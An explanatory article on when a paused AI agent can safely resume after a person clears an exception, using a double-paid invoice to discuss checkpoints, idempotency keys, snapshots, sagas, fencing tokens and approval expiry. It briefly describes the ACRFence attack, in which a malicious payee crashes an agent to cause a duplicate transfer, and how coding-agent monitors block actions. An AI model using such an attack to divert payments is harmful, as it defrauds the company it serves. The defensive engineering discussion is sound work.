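# When an autonomous AI process can safely resume after a human has cleared an exception

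## Exceptions, clearances and what resuming involves

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other programs or sending messages (following Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Many organisations now leave agents in unattended operation, where nobody watches or approves each step. Eventually such an agent meets an exception, an event that it cannot handle or is not allowed to handle alone, and it stops and waits. A clearance is a person's decision, after looking into the exception, that it is settled and the process may go on. The process then resumes, continuing from a saved state instead of starting afresh. The hand-back is the return of control from the person to the automation.

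Stops are common. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user) lasted about 45 seconds when Anthropic measured it in late 2025 and early 2026. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. These figures are probably out of date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in a mode where an automatic check replaces the user's approval of each action. With fewer prompts, the agent runs unattended for longer, and a person who is called in has seen less of what came before.

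### An invoice held over a weekend

Suppose an agent that pays supplier invoices receives one on Friday for 8,400 euros, with bank details that differ from those in the company's supplier record. That can mean fraud or that the supplier has changed banks, so the agent holds the invoice and sends a query to the accounts department. On Saturday, an employee who hasn't seen the query pays the invoice by hand. On Monday, a clerk opens the query, calls the supplier, confirms that the new account is genuine, and clears the exception. The agent then resumes where it left off and pays the invoice a second time.

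The clerk did nothing wrong in any ordinary sense. The query was about bank details, and the clerk answered it correctly. But confirming that the account was right did not settle whether the agent should make the payment on Saturday, and the answer to that question was no.

### How a process waits and continues

A process that has to wait from Friday to Monday can't be kept only in a computer's memory, since the machine may restart in the meantime. The agent framework, the software that runs an agent's steps, therefore saves a checkpoint, a copy of the process's state from which it can later continue. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) describes the general scheme, in which the framework records progress durably, pauses the run until outside input arrives, and continues it from the record.

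In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, the developer puts a call named "interrupt" at the point where the agent needs a person. When the run gets there, LangGraph saves the state under an identifier and waits indefinitely for an answer. The answer has to come in with the same identifier, because a new one would start an empty run. LangGraph then reruns the whole step that contains the call, rather than continuing from the line where it stopped, and the person's answer becomes the result of the call. If the invoice agent emailed the supplier about the new account earlier in the same step, the supplier gets a second email on Monday. LangChain therefore asks developers to make anything before the call idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once, as with setting an invoice's status to "on hold".

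Other systems rely more heavily on a log. In *Building AI Agents That Wait For Humans*, Sattiraju (2026) builds a sample on Microsoft's cloud in which an agent diagnoses a fault at 2 a.m. and an engineer approves the repair at 9. The process uses no computing power in between. After the approval, the software runs the program again from the top, but it looks up the stored result of each completed step instead of repeating the step. Each stored result is a recorded outcome, a durable entry that records whether a step took effect and with what result.

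The log can miss an action if the machine crashes before the framework records it. If a bank has already accepted a payment, for example, the framework may well try to send it again. In *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide to the workflow system Temporal, Phillip recommends querying the outside system before changing anything in it, and attaching an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request.

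A checkpoint covers only the process. Restoring it does not undo external effects, which are changes outside the process, such as a payment or a sent message. Researchers can avoid this problem in a test by restoring the agent's surroundings too. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, includes those surroundings in the checkpoint along with the agent's history, and lets the model act only after checks on things like database values and earlier tool outputs have passed. A company can restore its agent to Friday afternoon's state, but it cannot do the same with its bank account. The "unpaid" entry in the invoice agent's checkpoint is stale state, because it was true when the framework stored it but is false by Monday. LangChain advises developers to look up prices, stock or policies again after a long wait: "Do not assume the pre-pause world is still valid."

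### Approval, fault and halt

How far anyone can trust the saved state depends a good deal on why the process stopped.

With a request for approval, the process stops on purpose, before it does something. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for when an agent should do this:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B$$

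Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance of success, $\tau$ a confidence threshold, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}}$ the set of irreversible actions, and $B$ the amount the agent may spend on its own. If an agent's whole job is paying people, the middle term, read literally, stops it at every invoice, so a company would have to narrow the set, perhaps to payments into unfamiliar accounts. Anthropic describes the same tension in general terms, saying that an agent that pauses at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

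Many of these stops aren't about permission. When Anthropic sorted the reasons Claude Code stopped itself, the largest group (35%) was offering the user a choice between approaches. Missing credentials or access made up 12%, and approval in the narrow sense 11%. Claude did the sorting, so these shares are best treated as approximate. All these stops leave the process in a tidy state, because the developer or the agent chose the stopping point and the risky action hasn't happened yet. The invoice query is the easy case because it is this kind of stop, but it can still go wrong, as it does here.

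A fault or crash can happen at any moment, including halfway through a payment, and someone then has to repair the cause and find out what the process had already done. Business software had this problem long before AI agents. *Workflow Exception Patterns*, by Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, sorts workflow exceptions into five groups: a task fails, a deadline passes, a needed resource is missing, a signal arrives from outside, or the process breaks a rule it must keep. Their framework assumes that the system can immediately detect an exception and its type. That seems optimistic for a crash during a payment, when nobody can yet tell whether the exception is "paid, but not recorded" or "never paid".

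A monitor or a person can also halt a process that would otherwise have continued. According to Anthropic, the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocks single actions and the agent usually tries another approach, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool switches to manual approvals. Cursor reports that a similar check in its coding tool blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted at least once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. People also step in for more mundane reasons. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow,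 hanging or doing too much.

A halt differs from the other stops because the process itself may be the problem. After a request for approval, the goal is to restore the saved state exactly, but doing this after a halt for misbehaviour also restores the plan that led to the halt.

### Clearing the exception and permitting the restart

Clearing an exception involves two judgements, that the exception is settled and that the process may go on. The clerk's phone call is good evidence for the first but almost no evidence for the second. Software tends to merge them. In Sattiraju's sample, one click on "Approve" records the decision and resumes the process. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise defines escalation as an interruption that lasts until a higher authority, which may be another agent, responds, with no separate check on the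 state of the world before the process resumes.

The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) goes further by saving the tool's name, its parameters, the entities involved and a risk assessment when an action needs approval. After approval, the system resumes from the exact point of suspension with "no parameter drift". This prevents anyone from changing 8,400 euros to 84,000, or swapping the account, between the clerk's approval and the payment. But it doesn't account for what happened on Saturday, and if anything it makes the second payment more certain.

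Some designs do separate the two judgements. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to permit it. It lists restarting a safety-critical industrial process among the operations that need approval, which makes the restart a separate decision. LangChain advises companies that handle approvals in a separate system to treat the signal to resume only as notice that the operator is back. The agent then looks up the job's status in that system and waits again if approval is still pending. For the invoice, the equivalent would be a lookup in the payment ledger between the clerk's click and the transfer, which a program could do in under a second.

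The example yields six questions that apply to any restart:

1. Is the cause gone? The clerk has confirmed the new account, but if the supplier record still shows the old one, next month's invoice will stop for the same reason. And a clerk who clicked "approve" without ringing anyone would have set the agent going with the cause untouched.
2. What has already taken effect? The supplier has the money. The agent's own log shows no payment, and the log is accurate, because the agent didn't make one. An answer has to cover what people and other systems did as well as what the process did.
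3. Do the saved parts belong together? A checkpoint might combine the agent's message history, a draft payment and a copy of the supplier record. If the clerk corrects the record while the draft still carries the old account number, the agent resumes with pieces from two different moments.
4. Is the world still as the saved state assumes? "Unpaid" is the assumption that fails here, but the company's cash position or the agent's spending limit could have changed too. The agent can even be the source of the change: in the *Agent-First Tool API* design it may carry on with other tasks while one action awaits approval. Phillip's system lets the person who submitted a document withdraw it during the wait, which would have helped on Saturday if the colleague had known that there was anything to withdraw.
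5. Does the clearance cover exactly the next action, and only once? The clerk approved one sum to one account, and hardly meant to approve whatever that supplier sends next. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a decision takes effect only if it carries the identifier of the pending request. Khan points out that a system can use one approval twice while the payment goes out once, which leaves the effects right and the approval trail wrong. (How long an approval stays good is a further matter; Sattiraju's sample stops waiting for one after 72 hours.)
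6. How much autonomy returns, and under what watch? The agent could pay this invoice and stop, or go on through the whole queue with nobody looking. Claude Code's fall back to manual approvals is an intermediate arrangement, in which work continues but a person again approves the actions.

### Resuming, starting again or finishing by hand

The clerk doesn't have to resume the process. Russell and colleagues list fifteen ways to handle a task when an exception occurs. For a task already under way, the options include continuing it, restarting it, reassigning it, marking it as failed, and marking it as complete so that later tasks can run. Someone must separately decide whether to leave the exception's effects alone, roll them back or compensate for them, for example by asking the supplier for a refund.

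Resuming takes little effort and keeps the work done so far, but it also restores everything else in the checkpoint, including any stale state.

Starting from scratch gets rid of the stale state. A fresh run would read the invoice and the ledger again, and might find Saturday's payment if the colleague had booked it. But it repeats the computation, and because it has no record of what the first run did, it may also repeat external effects such as the email to the supplier. It also loses the clerk's answer. Unless someone has updated the supplier record, the new run compares the same two account numbers and stops at the same place.

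In *Raven* (2026), a system that coordinates several agents, a suspended step produces a report with the missing condition, the evidence, the later steps it blocks and a deadline for deciding. The coordinating system, consulting the user where necessary, can then continue the step with a message attached, keeping all finished work but limiting the number of further attempts. It can also abandon the step, along with any steps that depend on it. Or it can draw up a new plan, which runs under a new identifier linked to the old run, so that completed work stays available and the old records stay intact.

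Finishing by hand suits a task that is nearly done or that the agent handles badly. In 7% of the interruptions that Anthropic sorted, users wanted to take the next step themselves, for instance to test or deploy the code. Finishing by hand takes a person's time, and the automation's records will be wrong unless someone enters the result. Someone made Saturday's payment by hand, and nobody entered it. On Monday, someone needed to mark the task complete, attach the reference of Saturday's payment, and let the agent move on to the next invoice. Russell and colleagues include this option in their list.

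## What recovery theory says about saved state and repeated actions

Long before AI agents existed, computer scientists had to recover databases, telephone systems and long scientific calculations after failures. Most of what they learned applies to a paused agent with little change.

### Which saved parts fit together

The invoice agent's state is spread over several machines. One holds its message history and draft payment, another holds the supplier record, and the bank holds the account. Nobody can copy them all at the same instant, because the machines share no clock. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too wide for one picture, so several photographers each capture a part while the birds keep moving, and the combined picture still has to make sense.

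Their example is a system of two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If someone records the first process while it holds the token, and then records the channel between the two just after the token has left the process, the combined record contains two tokens, which the system can never have. If they instead record the channel while it is still empty, and then the process after it has sent the token, the combined record contains none. If the token were 8,400 euros, the same mistake would show the money both in the company's account and on its way to the supplier, or in neither place.

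The condition that rules this out is short. Let $n$ be the number of messages that the sender's saved state counts as sent along a channel, and $m$ the number that the receiver's saved state counts as received. The parts fit together only if

$$n \ge m$$

and the saved channel holds exactly the messages from $m+1$ to $n$. So it's fine if the agent has sent a payment order that the bank hasn't received, since the order may be on its way. But if the bank has received an order that the agent never sent, the snapshot describes something that can't have happened. An effect may appear in a snapshot only if its cause does too.

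Chandy and Lamport's algorithm records a consistent global state without stopping the system. A process saves its own state and then sends a marker along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else. A process that receives its first marker saves its own state at once and records that channel as empty. If a process has already saved its state when a marker arrives, it records the messages that came along that channel between the save and the marker as "in transit". The algorithm requires channels that deliver everything in order and participants that all handle markers. A company can arrange that among its own agents, but its bank will not save its ledger in response to a marker from the company's invoice agent.

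Without coordination, restarting one process can force others to roll back too. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that when a sender goes back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver has to go back to a point before it received it. That can invalidate messages the receiver sent afterwards. If each process saves its state independently, the rollback may spread until every process is back at the beginning, which they call the domino effect.

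A consistent snapshot can still contain stale state, such as Friday's "unpaid". Chandy and Lamport call a property stable if, once true, it stays true in every state that the system can reach from there. Refunds aside, "the supplier has received the money" is stable, so a saved "paid" is still correct on Monday. "The supplier is still waiting for the money" can stop being true, so an agent that resumes has to check it again before relying on it.

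### Effects that nobody can roll back

In the survey, recovery is correct if the system's internal state after the restart is consistent with what the outside world could observe before the failure. The restored state need not have actually occurred, as long as it could have occurred in a run without a failure and fits what the system has already done to the outside world.

Inside the system, a recovery protocol can meet this standard by rolling back the receiver along with the sender. But it can't undo a character that a printer has printed or take back notes that a cash machine has handed out. If the invoice agent pays and then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, its state shows no payment order sent ($n$ is 0), but the bank has received one ($m$ is 1), and the protocol can't roll back the bank.

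Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends, whatever fails later. This is called the output-commit problem. Inputs need similar care because the outside world may be unable to produce them again, so systems commonly save each input before the program processes it. For the invoice agent, this means that the framework stores the clerk's answer before acting on it. Otherwise, a crash just after the clearance would lose it, and someone would have to ask the clerk again.

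Output commit takes time. If the processes coordinate their checkpoints, they need a new system-wide checkpoint before any of them can send something out. Even then, output commit only guarantees that the process can get back to the point of sending, and doesn't establish whether the message went out.

### Paying and recording are two steps

The company records the payment on its own disk, but the payment happens at the bank. One has to come first, and the machine can crash in between. If both were in the same database, a single transaction could cover them, since a database transaction takes effect completely or not at all.

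In a variant of the invoice example, the account number raises no query. The agent is due to pay the 8,400 euros at 5 p.m. on Friday, the machine crashes around that time, and a clerk restarts the agent at 9 a.m. on Monday.

| Order of steps | At the bank after the crash | In the agent's record | On resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then record | Paid | Nothing | Pays a second time |
| Record, then pay | Not paid | "Paid" | Skips the invoice, and the supplier gets nothing |
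| Record the intention, pay, record the result | Paid or not paid | "About to pay" | Has no basis for choosing |

The last row looks like an improvement and does help a little, because the agent can at least flag the invoice as doubtful. But it doesn't solve the problem. Let $x$ be the number of payments that the bank made before the crash (0 or 1), and $d$ the number that the agent makes after resuming. The invoice comes out right only if

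$$x + d = 1$$

The agent has to choose $d$ from its record, which is the same for $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. It therefore makes the same choice in both cases, and that choice is wrong in one of them. More entries don't help, because the crash can always fall between the last entry before the payment and the first one after it.

So either someone has to find out $x$ from outside the agent's record, or the receiver has to make a repeat harmless. Otherwise, the developer has to choose which error to risk. If $p$ is the chance that the payment went through, sending it again is better when $(1-p)$ times the cost of a missed payment exceeds $p$ times the cost of a double one. Repeating a reminder email is probably fine, but most companies would rather miss a payment and hear from the supplier than pay twice.

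### Idempotency keys

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) lists five possible outcomes when a client gives up waiting for a reply: the service may have executed the request before answering, or it may execute it later, partially, more than once, or not at all. An agent in this position doesn't need to know which occurred if it sent an idempotency key and the service executes the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and continues an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then re-send the request with the same key until it gets an answer, and the effect happens exactly once in all five cases.

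Whether a receiver recognizes a repeated request depends on how long it keeps the key. *Idempotent requests*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, explains that the older version of Stripe's interface can remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old. After the key is removed, a request that reuses it counts as new. The newer version has a 30-day window, according to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*. Keys are valid for 48 hours at Lead Bank and for fifteen minutes at the payment provider Nuvei.

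There are 64 hours between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. An agent that re-sends Friday's payment on Monday with the right key is protected under the 30-day window but not at Lead Bank or Nuvei. Under Stripe's older rules, protection isn't guaranteed. These windows suit a dropped connection, the case the providers' own guides describe, but are poorly suited to an exception that waits for a person.

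The agent also has to send the *same* key, which is not trivial when a language model writes the request. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which a dishonest payee controls one of the outside services that an agent calls, and uses it to crash the agent just after a successful transfer. The framework restores the checkpoint, the model rewrites the request with a different reference number, and the bank accepts it as a new transaction. An ordinary crash at the same moment would cause the same problem. The framework should therefore create the key itself and save it before the first attempt, or derive it from something fixed like the invoice number.

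A clearance can also lead to a duplicate payment if it changes the request. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, forbids clients to reuse a key with different request content, and Stripe returns an error if someone tries. This sensibly protects against mix-ups, but if the clerk corrects the account number during the pause, the agent has to send the corrected payment under a new key. The new key won't prevent a second payment if the old request went through, so someone has to rule that out before the agent sends the corrected one.

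A key wouldn't have prevented the double payment in the original story either. The employee who paid by hand on Saturday didn't use the agent's key, so the bank had no way to match the two payments.

### Looking it up at the receiver

The agent could instead check with the bank whether the payment is there and pay only if it isn't. This finds Saturday's payment if the agent searches by supplier and amount, but not if it searches by its own reference number.

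According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, the method works only if the effect of the first request is visible by the time the agent reads. If the service can execute a request late, checking can't guarantee a single payment. The agent might find no payment and send it again while the first request is still in a queue, and then both would go through. Waiting longer before checking makes this less likely, but unless the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can never be sure that a missing payment won't still go through.

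A long pause makes the lookup more reliable but may outlast the key. Minutes after a crash, the key is still valid, but the lookup is at its least reliable. After a weekend, the key may well have expired, but a request sent on Friday has almost certainly either taken effect or failed. A bank that books Friday evening's transfers on Monday morning would be an exception. It seems sensible to do the lookup first, then resend the request with the original key if nothing turns up.

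### Making up for an action afterwards

If the agent has already paid twice, a further action might still get the money back. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses database transactions that run so long that they delay others. It proposes splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, with other work allowed in between. The database guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensating transactions run to amend the completed part. An invoice run structured as a saga might reserve the budget, pay the supplier and book the entry. The compensating transactions would release the budget, ask for a refund and reverse the entry.

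Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, distinguish compensating for a transaction from undoing it. Compensation leads to a consistent state, but not necessarily the one that would have existed if the original transaction had never run. They give the example of a customer who returns goods. The shop may refund the price or give only store credit. The sale may also have triggered an order to the shop's supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and somebody has to decide what to do about each. Korth and his colleagues also want compensation to cover transactions that were valid to the system but turn out to be mistaken for outside reasons discovered later. Monday's second payment fits that description.

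Korth and colleagues require a compensation, once started, to complete. A database can ensure this for its own entries, but a refund depends on the supplier, who may refuse or be bankrupt. Compensation also assumes that the original action happened. If the agent asks for a refund after Friday's crash without first settling $x$, it may be asking for money it never sent. The refund request is also an external effect, so a crash between sending and recording it raises the original problem again.

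### Keeping a second worker out

The employee and the agent handled the same invoice, and neither had any sign that the other was working on it. The usual way to prevent this is a lock, which a worker has to take before working on the job. Locks normally expire after a set time so that a crashed worker doesn't hold one forever. A lock that expires is called a lease.

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) shows how a lease can fail. A worker takes the lease and stalls, the lease expires, and a second worker takes over. The first worker then resumes as though it still held the lease. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't fix this, because the worker can stall between the check and the write. Kleppmann considers stalls of seconds or minutes, such as when GitHub's network delayed messages by about 90 seconds. An agent waiting for a clerk can stall for days, so it should expect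 its lease to have expired when it resumes.

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time a worker takes the lease. In his example, the first worker gets token 33 and the second gets 34. Once the storage has accepted a write with 34, it rejects any write with 33. etcd, a data store that other programs use to coordinate, provides two small demonstration programs that reproduce the failure and the fix.

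In the invoice example, the agent takes token 33 on Friday and the employee takes 34 on Saturday, so a service that checks tokens would reject the agent's payment on Monday. Banks don't check their customers' tokens, so the company would have to send every payment, including those made by hand, through its own service. The token also blocks only writes that arrive in the wrong order. If the agent's payment with 33 reaches the service before the employee's with 34, both go through. To prevent that, the service also has to check whether the invoice is already paid, or use one key per invoice, whoever pays it.

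### Restoring a snapshot or replaying a log

Restoring a snapshot returns the process to its last save, and everything after that point runs again. This method requires little of the program. But the second run may differ from the first, so Elnozahy and colleagues consider the method ill suited to programs that often interact with the outside world.

Replay also starts from a checkpoint, but then feeds the process the recorded events in their original order until it reaches the state it was in before the failure. Replay relies on what the survey calls the piecewise deterministic assumption. The log contains every event that the program can't determine by itself, such as an incoming message, and between such events the same starting state always leads to the same output.

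For an AI agent, those events include the model's replies. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a different reply the second time. Replay works only if the framework stores each reply and returns the stored one. Doing so also keeps the reference number from changing, because the stored reply contains the old number.

The timing of log writes also matters. With pessimistic logging, the framework stores each event before anything can depend on it, which slows normal running. With optimistic logging, the process runs ahead and the framework stores events in batches. If the process crashes before a batch is stored, other processes may depend on an event that can't be reproduced, and they have to roll back as well, which the bank can't do. The survey describes a compromise in which a process puts off logging until it next communicates. An agent could likewise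 read and draft without waiting for the log, as long as the framework stores the model's reply before the agent pays.

Agent frameworks often mix the two methods. LangGraph, for example, restores a checkpoint and then reruns the interrupted step. *ACRFence* surveyed 12 major frameworks and found that none enforces exactly-once execution of tool calls. Khan has since written a formal contract for how such software should resume.

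### A new version on Monday

Replay assumes that the program has not changed since the original run. It can go wrong if, over a weekend, a developer releases new code, somebody edits the prompt, or the provider replaces the model.

Suppose Friday's code compares the account numbers, asks the clerk for approval and then pays, while Monday's version checks a sanctions list before asking the clerk. During replay, the new code reaches the sanctions check and needs a result, but the next log entry is the clerk's "approved". Software that matches entries by position would treat that approval as a passed sanctions check. Matching by name is better, because the software would find no entry for the check and would either run it or stop with an error. The failure is less noticeable with a restored snapshot. If its saved position is "next step: pay", the run continues from there and never reaches the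 new check.

A changed prompt causes no such mismatch, so it's easier to miss. For example, Friday's prompt might let the agent pay up to 10,000 euros on its own, while Monday's lowers the limit to 5,000. If the agent concluded on Friday that a payment of 8,400 euros was within its limit, that conclusion comes back with the log or the message history, and the rest of the run follows the new prompt but builds on a decision made under the old one. A new model likewise continues from the old model's unfinished reasoning, which it may interpret differently or might never have produced itself. By the survey's standard, such a run is suspect even if nothing crashes, because it may be one that neither version would have produced without the pause.

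Keeping the old version available for old runs avoids mixing versions. This works when the pause had nothing to do with the software. But if a bug caused the exception, the new version contains the fix, and finishing the run on the old one brings the bug back.

A more careful approach is to save the version with the checkpoint and, if the version has changed, keep the recorded outcomes but work out the conclusions again. For example, "The bank accepted this payment under this reference" remains true whatever code runs next, but the new version should recheck "This invoice is within the limit." Frameworks can't always distinguish outcomes from conclusions, particularly when both are in the same message history, so developers would need to store them separately from the start.

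### The clerk and the bank

Elnozahy and colleagues assume that a process stops when it fails, so they leave out failures in which it keeps running and does the wrong thing. Their assumption fits a crash well, but not an agent that someone halted for misbehaving, and a consistent checkpoint doesn't help in that case.

The theory is even less help in judging whether the clerk's decision was correct. A recovery protocol stores and replays a clearance like any other input. If the clerk rang the number printed on a forged invoice and a fraudster confirmed the account, a system that follows the protocol perfectly will still pay the fraudster. It will avoid paying twice, but after a crash it will restore the mistaken approval with the rest of its state.

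The survey models the outside world, which here includes the bank, as keeping no state and taking no part in recovery. Real banks keep ledgers, answer queries and often recognise keys, but each bank decides how. Jena and Dalal warn that a client can't assume a server will respect a key unless the client knows this beforehand. They list companies that already use keys under various names, so an agent that deals with several providers has to follow each one's rules. Many receivers, such as a supplier's web form or an ordinary mailbox, neither accept keys nor offer a way to look anything up, so $x$ stays unknown until someone phones and asks.

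## How long an approval stays valid and when control may be handed back

A recovery protocol replays the clerk's approval however old it is. Suppose the clerk approves the invoice on Monday morning, but the agent has other work queued and gets to the payment on Wednesday. The approval was right on Monday but may no longer be right, depending on what has happened since. Handing back control raises a similar question about how settled things must be before a person lets the agent run unattended again. Much of the formal work on both questions comes from control engineering and robotics, where delays last seconds rather than days.

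### How fast approvals go out of date

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied systems that adjust themselves while running, such as a sensor network that changes its radio settings when there is interference. A controller proposes an adjustment, a language model approves or rejects it, and the system carries out approved adjustments, while conditions keep changing. If the approval takes 2 seconds and the controller acts every quarter of a second, the approval is eight steps old when the system acts on it. The researchers count the approval's age from when the system took its reading of conditions, not from when the model answered. For the clerk, the age would count from the last look at the ledger, which may be hours before the clerk clicks "approve".

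To measure the effect, they took recorded runs from five simulated systems, held each proposed action fixed, and applied the same rule to it under the original conditions and under later ones. After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3% of proposals in SimDex, which assigns jobs to servers, and for 48.4% in DeltaIoT, the sensor network. These figures include proposals that went from unacceptable to acceptable, which is a missed opportunity but not a danger. Of the approvals that were correct when given, 3.4% to 24.7% were no longer correct after eight steps.

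An approval's age alone was a poor guide to whether it was still valid. In mRUBiS, a simulated marketplace that repairs itself, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. But in DeltaIoT and SimTune, a simulator for cloud workloads, the share was near 48% after one step and barely changed afterwards, so a faster approver would hardly have helped. Any single expiry time would be too long for some of these systems and needlessly short for others.

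Shraga and colleagues therefore estimate a separate lifetime for each approval:

$$\delta = \min\left(\delta_{\max},\ \frac{\max(m, 0)}{\max(v, \varepsilon)}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the margin between the current reading and the limit, and $v$ is the recent volatility, a running average of how much the reading changes per step. The cap $\delta_{\max}$ and the small number $\varepsilon$ keep an approval from lasting forever when the reading is not changing. Suppose the network may lose at most 0.10 of its messages, it currently loses 0.06, and that fraction has recently changed by an average of 0.01 per step. The margin is 0.04, so the approval is valid for four steps. If it arrives after eight steps, the system discards it and uses a fallback the developer chose in advance.

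The table shows the share of correct approvals that had become incorrect eight steps later, under this rule and under versions that use only one of its two parts.

| Simulated system | No expiry check | Full rule | Margin only | Volatility only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | 24.0% | 0% | 0% | 23.9% |
| SimTune | 24.7% | 0% | 0% | 24.0% |
| mRUBiS | 13.8% | 1.8% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Switch (object detection) | 6.8% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
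| SimDex | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6% |

A rule can reach zero by blocking almost everything, so using the margin alone may not be the best option even though it looks best. Shraga and colleagues measured how much the rules reduced performance only in DeltaIoT. The average reward there was −960 both without a check and with the full rule, −1,050 with the margin alone, and −1,200 with a fixed deadline. The full rule therefore did not lower the average reward in that system, but its effect on reward in the other four is unknown.

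The rule is a heuristic. If the reading could never move by more than $b$ per step, an approval would certainly survive $K$ steps whenever $Kb \le m$. The rule replaces the worst-case change $b$ with a recent average, which reacts slowly because each new change has a weight of only one tenth. For example, suppose message loss jumps from 0.03 to 0.06 in one step after a calm period with an average change of 0.01. The average rises only to 0.012, so the rule keeps the approval valid for three steps. If loss keeps rising by 0.03 per step, it passes the limit after two steps.

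All the approvers in the study are automated, and the test of the rule used the fixed checker instead of a language model. In a separate test on DeltaIoT, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approvals from four language models were invalid by the time they were used, but these figures include approvals that were wrong from the start. Shraga and colleagues argue that the hazard exists for any delayed approver who judges a changing situation. That seems right for a clerk too, but an accounts department can't use percentages from simulator steps to estimate what share of its approvals expires over a weekend.

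### One state and one use

An event can also end an approval, without anyone having to estimate how long the approval should last. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe EffectMatch, software they built to sit between an agent and the systems it changes. In their example, an agent has approval to change an invoice's status from "pending" to "paid". EffectMatch accepts that approval only once, and only while the state of the task and the version of the plan are the same as when it was granted. If someone blocks the supplier a second later, the state no longer matches and the approval is void.

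EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the action starts. If the machine then crashes, a retry needs a new approval. In the Friday crash, this risks a missed payment to avoid a double payment.

The approval specifies the result as well as the command. For a database, EffectMatch makes the change in a transaction that it holds open, collects everything that changed, and commits only if this matches what the application approved. If the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch cancels both the notification and the original change. It can't hold back a remote payment this way, so it checks the outcome afterwards and blocks dependent steps if the outcome is wrong or unclear.

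Zhang and colleagues tested this on 206 simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, with three runs of each. When they deliberately left out a required change, plain execution saved a wrong result in 354 of 618 runs, a workflow that cancels on any error message did so in 138, and EffectMatch did so in none. EffectMatch also let all 618 correct runs through, while the error-based workflow stopped 21 of them because the agent had hit an error and recovered. But EffectMatch had an advantage here, since the "approved" result was the saved result of an earlier correct run. A smaller test of twelve tasks is more convincing, because they worked out the approved result beforehand from the request and the business rules. In that test, EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results.

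Further tests removed the software's protections one at a time. Without the single-use rule, all 20 attempts to replay an approval produced a duplicate effect. Without the tie to a particular state and run, the software accepted all 45 approvals that belonged to a different run. These cases were designed to trigger the missing protection, so the results show that each protection makes a difference, but not how often a company would need it.

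Another test stopped the process after it had saved a correct result but before it recorded that it had finished. None of the 90 runs continued. That is safe, but someone then has to inspect and reconcile each run.

EffectMatch can check Monday's approval of the original invoice only against the state it can access. The approval would have failed if Saturday's payment had changed the invoice's status. But nobody entered that payment, so the status was still "unpaid" and the approval would have passed as current.

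### Which saved facts are worth rechecking

An agent that resumes could recheck everything in its checkpoint, but some checks require a phone call. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) models the choice of whether to recheck for an agent working from notes that were all true when written. In the paper's simulation, an agent that rechecked nothing succeeded in 85.8% of the steps that relied on a note that was still true, and in 6.3% of those that relied on a note that had become false.

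Let $q$ be the probability that a saved fact is now false. If the fact was certainly true at the last check and nobody has looked for a time $t$, then

$$q(t) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}\left(1 - e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which such facts become false and $\mu$ the rate at which they become true again. The value of finding out is

$$\min\{\,q\,\ell,\ (1-q)\,g\,\}$$

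with $\ell$ the loss from acting on a false fact and $g$ the gain missed by ignoring a true one. This value is small when the fact is almost surely true, and also when it is almost surely false, since the agent can then simply stop using it. Wu and colleagues multiply it by how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer will remain useful. ERRAND, their scheduler, pays for a check only if the result exceeds a going price, which rises when the budget for checks is tight.

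Suppose the invoice agent has recorded that the company's account holds enough money. This might change about every three weeks in either direction, so both rates are 0.002 per hour. A failed payment costs 100 euros, a needless delay costs 20 euros, and asking the treasurer takes 5 euros' worth of time. For a single payment, asking is worthwhile when $q$, the probability that the record is no longer true, is between 5% and 75%. After an hour, $q$ is 0.2%, and it passes 5% after about 26 hours. If the agent recorded the balance on Friday evening, $q$ is 11% by Monday morning, 64 hours later, so the agent should ask then.

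The answer depends heavily on how much could be lost. If acting on a false fact could lose the whole 8,400 euros, the same check is worth its cost after about 18 minutes. An automatic ledger lookup costs so little that the agent may as well do it every time, so the calculation is most useful for checks that take up a person's time.

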